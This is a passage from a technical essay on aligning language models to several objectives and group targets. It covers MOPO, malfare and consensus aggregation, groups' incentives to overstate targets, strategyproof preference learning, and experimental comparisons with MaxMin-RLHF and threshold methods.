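where the group weights ζ₁, …, ζ_N are positive and add up to 1. This takes each group's squared distance, raises it to the power q, averages the results and converts them back to the units of a distance. A larger q gives more influence to the groups that are furthest from their targets. These are the outcomes with the least malfare in the example.

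| q | Equal group weights | Weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.84, 1.32) | (0.975, 1.05) |
| 2 | (0.88, 1.24) | (0.92, 1.15) |
| 5 | (0.89, 1.22) | (0.91, 1.18) |
| Very large | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.9, 1.2) |

As q grows, the group weights matter less, and in the limit both groups fall short by 0.3. A designer who wants one group to count for more should therefore keep q small.

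With q = 1 and equal weights, malfare selects the same outcome as consensus here, but only because each target is held by only one group. Suppose nine groups share A's target and one group has B's. The intersection doesn't change, so consensus still gives (0.84, 1.32), while malfare with q = 1 and equal weights for all ten groups gives (1.06, 0.88). Consensus stops a large majority from outvoting a small group, but it equally protects a single group with an extreme demand.

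The two measures of failure can't differ without limit, however. For every reward vector s,

the largest D_n(s)² ≤ (distance from s to the intersection)² ≤ D₁(s)² + … + D_N(s)².

The first inequality holds because the intersection lies inside every target set. The second follows from each group's gap vector, which leads from s to the nearest point of that group's set and has no negative entries. Raising s on each reward by the largest entry for that reward in any gap vector gives a point at least as good as every group's nearest point, so every group accepts it. The squared length of this move is at most the sum of the squared lengths of the gap vectors. So an outcome that nearly satisfies each of a few groups is also close to one that satisfies them all.

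### A different direction and a slower guarantee

For consensus, the projection algorithm needs only one change, which is to project onto the intersection. This may take more work than projecting onto each set separately. For malfare, the algorithm projects the average reward vector s̄ onto each group's set and combines the gaps into the weights for the next policy:

ζ₁·D₁(s̄)^(2q−2)·(Π_W₁(s̄) − s̄) + … + ζ_N·D_N(s̄)^(2q−2)·(Π_W_N(s̄) − s̄).

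Malfare falls fastest in this direction, which is a weighted average of the groups' gaps when q = 1. As q increases, the most dissatisfied group soon dominates the direction. The outcome (1, 1) falls 0.2 short of A's target and 0.5 short of B's. With equal group weights, the next policy's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are in the ratio 1 to 2.5 for q = 1 and 1 to 98 for q = 3. A larger q also magnifies measurement errors. If a group's measured distance is 10% too large, its influence on the direction is 10% too large for q = 1 but 136% too large for q = 5.

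Theorem 5.2 covers malfare with a fixed dataset, and Theorem 5.5 covers comparisons that the system collects during training. In both, the optimisation error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2q)) after T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for a single target. The reason is the root in the definition of malfare. In their appendix, Xiong and Singh first bound the excess in the sum of the 2q-th powers, which shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Taking the 2q-th root then gives

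malfare ≤ least attainable malfare + (C/T)^(1/(2q)), for some constant C.

If C were 1, the last term would fall to 0.1 after 100 rounds for q = 1, 10,000 for q = 2 and 10 billion for q = 5.

The slow rate may matter less in practice than it seems from these numbers. The root is steep only near zero, so it loosens the bound most when a policy can satisfy every group. But such a policy has zero malfare for every q, so the designer can use q = 1 and keep the faster rate. When the groups conflict, the least malfare is a positive number M, and the excess is at most C/T divided by 2q·M^(2q−1), which shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This bound can still be very large. For M = 0.3 and q = 5, it is about 5,000 times C/T. In the running example without a penalty, the algorithm does much better than either bound. After 100 rounds, the average helpfulness is within 0.015 of its best value for every q in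 the table.

### The incentive to overstate a target

The algorithm gives more weight to whoever is further from their target, so a group can gain influence by claiming to want more than it does. Suppose A states a target of c_A and B states c_B. As long as both fall short of what they state, consensus leads to

s₁ = 1.2 + 0.2·c_A − 0.4·c_B, and s₂ = 3 − 2·s₁.

In the table, the groups first state honestly what they want. They then take turns responding, each asking for just enough to get what it really wants.

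| A states | B states | Outcome | A's real shortfall | B's real shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | (0.84, 1.32) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.625 | (0.75, 1.5) | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5.25 | 2.625 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.9 |

A's first exaggeration multiplies the real squared distance to the intersection by five, from 0.162 to 0.81. It works even though the target of 3 is impossible, since no policy can earn a helpfulness above 1.5. Malfare is easier to exploit in some cases. Against an honest B, A needs to state a target of only 2.1 when q is very large, and 1.65 when q = 1 and A has a group weight of 0.8. Exaggeration also hurts groups outside the dispute, because the constant in Xiong and Singh's convergence bounds grows with the largest stated target.

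A group doesn't always gain by overstating its target. If B wanted a harmlessness of only 0.5, a policy could satisfy both groups, and A would gain nothing by lying. A group that cares about several rewards can harm itself by overstating, because too high a target can lower the worst of those rewards.

Without a limit on the targets groups may state, the turns in the table never end. A limit stops the escalation but also affects the result. If no group may state more than 2, both state 2 and the outcome is (0.8, 1.4). A limit of 1.5 gives (0.9, 1.2). With a limit of 3, B can get its full 1.5 and the outcome is (0.75, 1.5).

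Economists know this pattern from votes in which the outcome is the average of the numbers people submit. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, show that when voters act strategically, the outcome is the median of their preferred outcomes and some numbers that depend on their voting weights. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, extend the result to a wider family of average rules. Both papers concern choices along a single line, like the frontier here. With a limit of 2, the helpfulness of 0.8 is the median of A's preferred 1.2, B's preferred 0.75 and the 0.8 that results when both groups state the limit. A designer who picks a limit only to rule out silly answers may therefore be choosing the compromise without noticing.

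### Can a rule make honesty the best policy?

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences generally lack this property. One of the methods they examine maximises the welfare of the worst-off annotator. For another, which maximises average welfare, they construct a case where a single annotator makes the result almost as bad as possible by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

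They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. They do this by turning the training problem into an election and applying a classic theorem, which says that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can give most voters a very poor outcome.

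That worst case needn't arise in practice, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Their rules use only which response each participant prefers in each pair, and the chance of giving a response never falls when more participants prefer it. One such rule, *random dictatorship*, follows the choice of a participant picked at random for each query. These rules are strategyproof, but random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people have a strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. On data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss of welfare.

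Their proof assumes that each person's welfare is linear in the average outcome, which does not hold with a target set. Suppose each group picks a policy that meets its stated target, and the system tosses a fair coin before every response to decide whose policy to use. If both groups state their targets honestly, the outcome is the average of (1.2, 0.6) and (0.75, 1.5), which is (0.975, 1.05). If A states 1.5 instead, its policy earns (1.5, 0) and the average becomes (1.125, 0.75), so A's real shortfall drops from 0.225 to 0.075. A gains by asking for extra helpfulness on its own turns to make up for B's. Tossing the coin only once and using the winner's policy for good removes this incentive, because a group gets exactly what it stated if it wins and its statement has no effect if it loses. The drawback is that the losing group has no say in how the system behaves.

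Another approach is to minimise the sum of plain distances instead of squared ones. When each voter names a preferred point, minimising squared distances gives the average, which a single voter can move anywhere. Minimising plain distances gives the *geometric median*, which El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) analyse in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. Each voter pulls the outcome with the same force however far away their point is, so a minority can't move it arbitrarily far. In the running example, minimising D_A + D_B gives (0.75, 1.5) however much A exaggerates, because each unit of helpfulness given up adds two units of harmlessness. But A bears the whole shortfall. Plain distances also don't remove every incentive to lie. With two or more dimensions, a voter can still misstate the *direction* of their preference, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in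 some configurations this brings the outcome closer to the voter's real preference by an arbitrarily large factor. They can bound the gain when there are many voters whose preferences come from a fixed distribution.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a median. Their method estimates each annotator's reward function separately, takes the median of the estimates for each feature of the responses, and evaluates policies pessimistically to allow for uncertainty. An annotator's possible gain from lying then shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. However, the guarantee requires the achievable feature averages to form a box, so that a policy can change each one without affecting the others. If the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, the running example's triangle violates this condition, as does any case where one reward has to fall for the other to rise. *Population-proportional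 alignment*, the approach of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), is not strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by lying when that group cares only about the probability of its favourite response.

Payments can make honesty each group's best strategy without giving up the best outcome. Sun and colleagues study groups that share a model trained to maximise their total reward, with a penalty for drift. Without payments, a group that puts some value on every response, but not equal value, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Their solution extends a standard auction rule in which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

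The same rule works for squared distances. If A is honest, it keeps a squared shortfall of 0.36² ≈ 0.130 and pays 0.18² ≈ 0.032 for B's, a total of 0.162. If A states 3, it has no shortfall but pays 0.9² = 0.81. Each group's total cost is the sum of everyone's squared distances, which honest reports minimise. The rule requires that squared distance measure what a shortfall is worth to a group in money, and that the groups can pay. It may suit departments sharing a training budget, but not members of the public consulted by a developer.

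## Experiments with language models

Xiong and Singh also ran MOPO on a real language model, first with one target and then with targets from two groups. They took much of the set-up from *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024). The starting model is Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023), fine-tuned on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Three ready-made reward models score helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and a separate policy maximises each score. MOPO ran for seven rounds and estimated average rewards from 100 samples. The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint of the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

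### The practical version of MOPO

Xiong and Singh ran a version of MOPO that averages the directions from successive rounds instead of the reward vectors. Their theorems do not cover this version.

There is still some reason to expect the method to work. If the averaged direction converges, and the best policy for the corresponding weights has a gap to the target in exactly that direction, then no policy is closer to the target, because the lower bound on D* for those weights equals that policy's distance. But no theorem guarantees that the direction converges, let alone within seven rounds.

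Combining the single-objective policies introduces another approximation, because the product formula applies to whole responses but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shi and colleagues' method, *multi-objective decoding* (MOD), applies the formula to each token separately. It raises each model's probability for the next token to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product.

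Applying the formula token by token instead of to whole responses can change the outcome a lot. Suppose two models with equal weights both begin with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" otherwise. After "Sorry", their probabilities are identical. After "Sure", there are two possible continuations, to which one model gives probabilities of 99% and 1% and the other gives 1% and 99%. Under the formula for whole responses, only 17% of responses begin with "Sure", because this difference lowers the product for every response that starts that way. Under token-by-token sampling, 50% begin with "Sure", because both models give the same probabilities for the first word.

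MOD does well in practice despite this. With equal weights on all three rewards, Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% higher overall reward than with *rewarded soups*, a method that averages the parameters of the single-objective models. MOD did worse than retraining the model on the weighted reward when the two objectives were harmlessness and humour, but retraining takes much more computation. MOD is an informative baseline for MOPO because both combine single-objective models. With MOD, the designer fixes the weights in advance, while MOPO derives them from the target.

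### Distance to a target with p = 0.5

Xiong and Singh first used targets with an aggregation exponent of 0.5 and five lists of importance weights. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOPO ended between 0.015 and 0.229 from the target, closer than every competing method at all five weightings. For harmlessness and humour, its distances ranged from 0.217 to 0.720, and MOD matched or slightly outperformed it at some weightings.

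In the first result, MOPO clearly wins on the measure it minimises. A linear method that uses the importance weights directly has a different objective, since it maximises the combined reward for p = 1. A loss for MOPO would be more surprising, so the humour results are more informative. They suggest either that the linear method's outcomes happened to lie near the target, or that MOPO had not finished improving.

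A small distance at p = 0.5 is also weak evidence that a policy balances its objectives. In the running example with equal weights, suppose the target is set at the highest reachable level, 1.125. A system that always refuses earns (0, 3). Its helpfulness could hardly be worse, but it is only 0.148 from the target set, which contains the point (0.145, 3.031). Some of MOPO's distances are larger. A designer has to look at the individual rewards to find out whether a policy neglects an objective.

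### The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF

Xiong and Singh also tested targets that depend on the lowest reward. For these targets, they compared their method with the one Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which has no target level. In each round, the MaxMin-RLHF method finds the lowest average reward and takes a training step that raises it, with the usual penalty for drift.

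Chakraborty and colleagues designed the method for groups of people rather than objectives. They were concerned that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices learns the majority's preferences. They tested this with simulated users from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Their method sorts users into clusters, fits a reward model to each, and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever cluster is worst off.

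They trained Tulu2-7B, an open model based on Llama 2, on three such datasets and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the win rates under the second group's preferences.

| Dataset | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ratio 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

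The evaluation used only 50 prompts. If each prompt gives one independent comparison, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average lead over the model trained on unequal groups is 12 points, about twice its standard error. The average lead over the model trained on equal groups is 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the method protects a small minority, but weak evidence that it helps when the groups are equal.

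Xiong and Singh applied the same max-min idea to objectives, with these results.

| Test | MOPO | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, lowest reward | 0.034 | −0.135 |
| Harmlessness and humour, lowest reward | 1.097 | 1.146 |
| Harmlessness and humour, distance to a target of 1.5 | about 0.45 | about 0.35 |

MOPO did better in the test with helpfulness. In the test with humour, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum and also came closer to the target, although Xiong and Singh describe MOPO's results as better overall. Each method's higher reward can be roughly estimated from its lower reward and its distance to the target. MOPO's lower reward was 0.40 short of 1.5 and its distance was 0.45, so its other reward was about 0.2 short. MaxMin-RLHF's lower reward was 0.35 short, almost its whole distance, so its other reward was close to 1.5 or above it.

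By Theorem 3.3, the policy nearest to an unreachable target can have a lower minimum than the max-min policy. That can't explain the humour result, because MOPO's policy was not the nearest one. The MaxMin-RLHF result implies that D* is at most about 0.35, so at least 0.1 of MOPO's distance was avoidable. Once the single-objective models exist, MOPO takes less compute than MaxMin-RLHF, because MaxMin-RLHF has to update the language model itself throughout.

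### Targets from two groups

In the two tests with two groups, MOPO performed best at three of five weightings in one and four of five in the other. In one of these tests, the second group's target excludes only negative rewards, which the first group's target already excludes. The intersection of the two targets is therefore the first group's target, and MOPO's distances are the same as in the corresponding single-group test. A harder test would use two groups whose targets a policy can reach separately but not together.

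### What a remaining distance can mean

Xiong and Singh do not report D* for any of their targets. When MOPO ends 0.720 from a target, the target may be out of reach and the policy nearly the best possible, or the target may be reachable and the policy far from it. A designer would lower the target in the first case and keep training in the second. An upper bound on the best weighted reward, using the final gap as the weights, could have helped to distinguish the two cases.

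The convergence theorem can't settle the question either. For a fixed dataset, the proof gives an optimisation error of 2B√m/√T, where B is at least 1 and grows with the range of the rewards. With two objectives and seven rounds, this is about 1.07B, which is larger than every distance that MOPO achieved. Even with B = 1, reducing the error term to 0.1 would take 800 rounds. The practical version may converge much faster, as MOPO did in the running example, but this would have to be measured.

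Sampling error also affects these comparisons. If the scores of single responses are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.14. Neither lead in lowest reward would then be statistically clear, since MOPO's lead with helpfulness is 0.17 and MaxMin-RLHF's lead with humour is 0.05. Noise also tends to raise measured distances, because distance is a convex function of the rewards, so a policy with a measured distance of 0.015 from the target may have reached it.

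### Newer tests of the lowest score

*Back to Blackwell* is the closest successor to these experiments. Its training method, PROSPER, trains a policy for high win rates on every criterion against any other policy. A language model is the judge, and each prompt can have its own checklist of criteria.

For each prompt, PROSPER samples answers from the current model and the starting model, and finds the criterion on which the current model does worst. It then adjusts the current model towards answers that win on that criterion. In principle, the method also has to search for the strongest opposing policy. But a penalty keeps that policy close to the starting model, which gives it a closed form and removes the need to train a second model.

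This objective is stricter than a target for average rewards. Suppose a model has win rates of 0.8 and 0.4 on two criteria for one prompt, and 0.4 and 0.8 for another. Its average win rate is 0.6 on both criteria, which meets a target of 0.5. But its lowest win rate on each prompt is 0.4, and PROSPER optimises the average of those minimums, so a strong criterion cannot make up for a weak one on the same prompt.

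*Back to Blackwell* reports that PROSPER beat every baseline on tests of instruction following and general chat. One rival approach uses similar checklists but combines them into a single score, using weights that a language model generates.

The paper also objects that earlier methods, including Xiong and Singh's, assume consistent preferences on each objective. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, since A would need a higher score than itself. In the experiments, judging each criterion separately made cycles less common but did not remove them. For such a judge, a reward vector and its distance to any target are at best approximations.

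### Newer tests of thresholds

Most recent work that sets explicit levels maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this without retraining the model. The system samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the response's helpfulness, c is its harmfulness and λ is a multiplier that the method calibrates in advance.

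The researchers varied the weight λ on Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. Average harm exceeded the threshold when λ was below the calibrated value, and the system gave up more helpfulness than necessary to meet the threshold when λ was above it. They found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. These results are direct evidence that a designer can state an acceptable level of harm and let an algorithm find the weight, at least when there is one threshold and the model can reach it.

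*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a training algorithm on the same kind of problem, using existing 7-billion-parameter models to score helpfulness and harm. Its experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several thresholds at once and maximises a weighted sum of the remaining objectives. Its convergence result applies to the last policy that training produces, which would be convenient for developers because they would rather deploy one model than a mixture of all the policies from training.

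Akhil Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, tests its threshold method on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using the small model phi-1.5 among others. It also varies the harmlessness threshold to trace a frontier. None of these threshold methods measures the distance to a target when no policy can reach it, and MOPO's guarantee differs most from theirs in that case.

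*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) shows that ordinary training software can handle non-linear objectives. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses (here eight) to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The non-linear version replaces the reward with an approximate derivative of the overall objective. MOPO applies the same principle when it turns the gradient of the squared distance into weights.

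The researchers wanted one model that could serve different preferences by choosing among its own samples. In a test where some users wanted short answers and others long ones, standard GRPO produced only medium-length answers. The non-linear version produced answers varied enough that selecting among them could satisfy either preference. They also trained Mistral 7B Instruct on helpfulness and harmlessness, and could then trade one against the other by picking the best of four samples.

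Rewards based on fixed rules would make targets easier to interpret. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* avoids learned reward models because their errors would add noise. Instead, it scores answers to mathematics problems 0 or 1 on each of accuracy, clarity and conciseness. An answer counts as clear, for example, if it shows its steps and boxes the result. The paper's linear baseline weights the objectives equally, but the same rewards would suit a target set. A target of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.9 for conciseness would mean that 80% of answers are accurate and 90% are concise, so the zero points and units would no longer be arbitrary.

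### Use in current training

New research still usually relies on weighted sums. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, observe that existing multi-objective methods rely on linear aggregation, explicit reward models or both. Their method doesn't use reward models, but the user must still supply weights.

Chen and colleagues address a problem in training, where a step that improves one objective can make another worse. An existing technique changes the direction of the step to help the objective that would gain least. They found that this correction can go too far and favour an objective that the user considers unimportant, so they limit the correction according to the user's weights. In tests of summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, they report consistently better trade-offs than other methods that work without reward models.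 These models are much newer than Llama 2, but the tests did not examine targets.

The max-min approach has been more widely adopted. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, describes MaxMin-RLHF and weighted sums as the two commonly used approaches and says both have practical limitations.

There is little sign that developers train models this way outside research. In the survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, Paxton (2026) writes that widely deployed training systems are not built as approachability algorithms. Paxton also warns that Blackwell's guarantee assumes exact best responses, while developers train neural networks with approximate methods on a problem that is not convex in the network's parameters. Proving comparable guarantees for such networks remains an open problem, according to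 Paxton.
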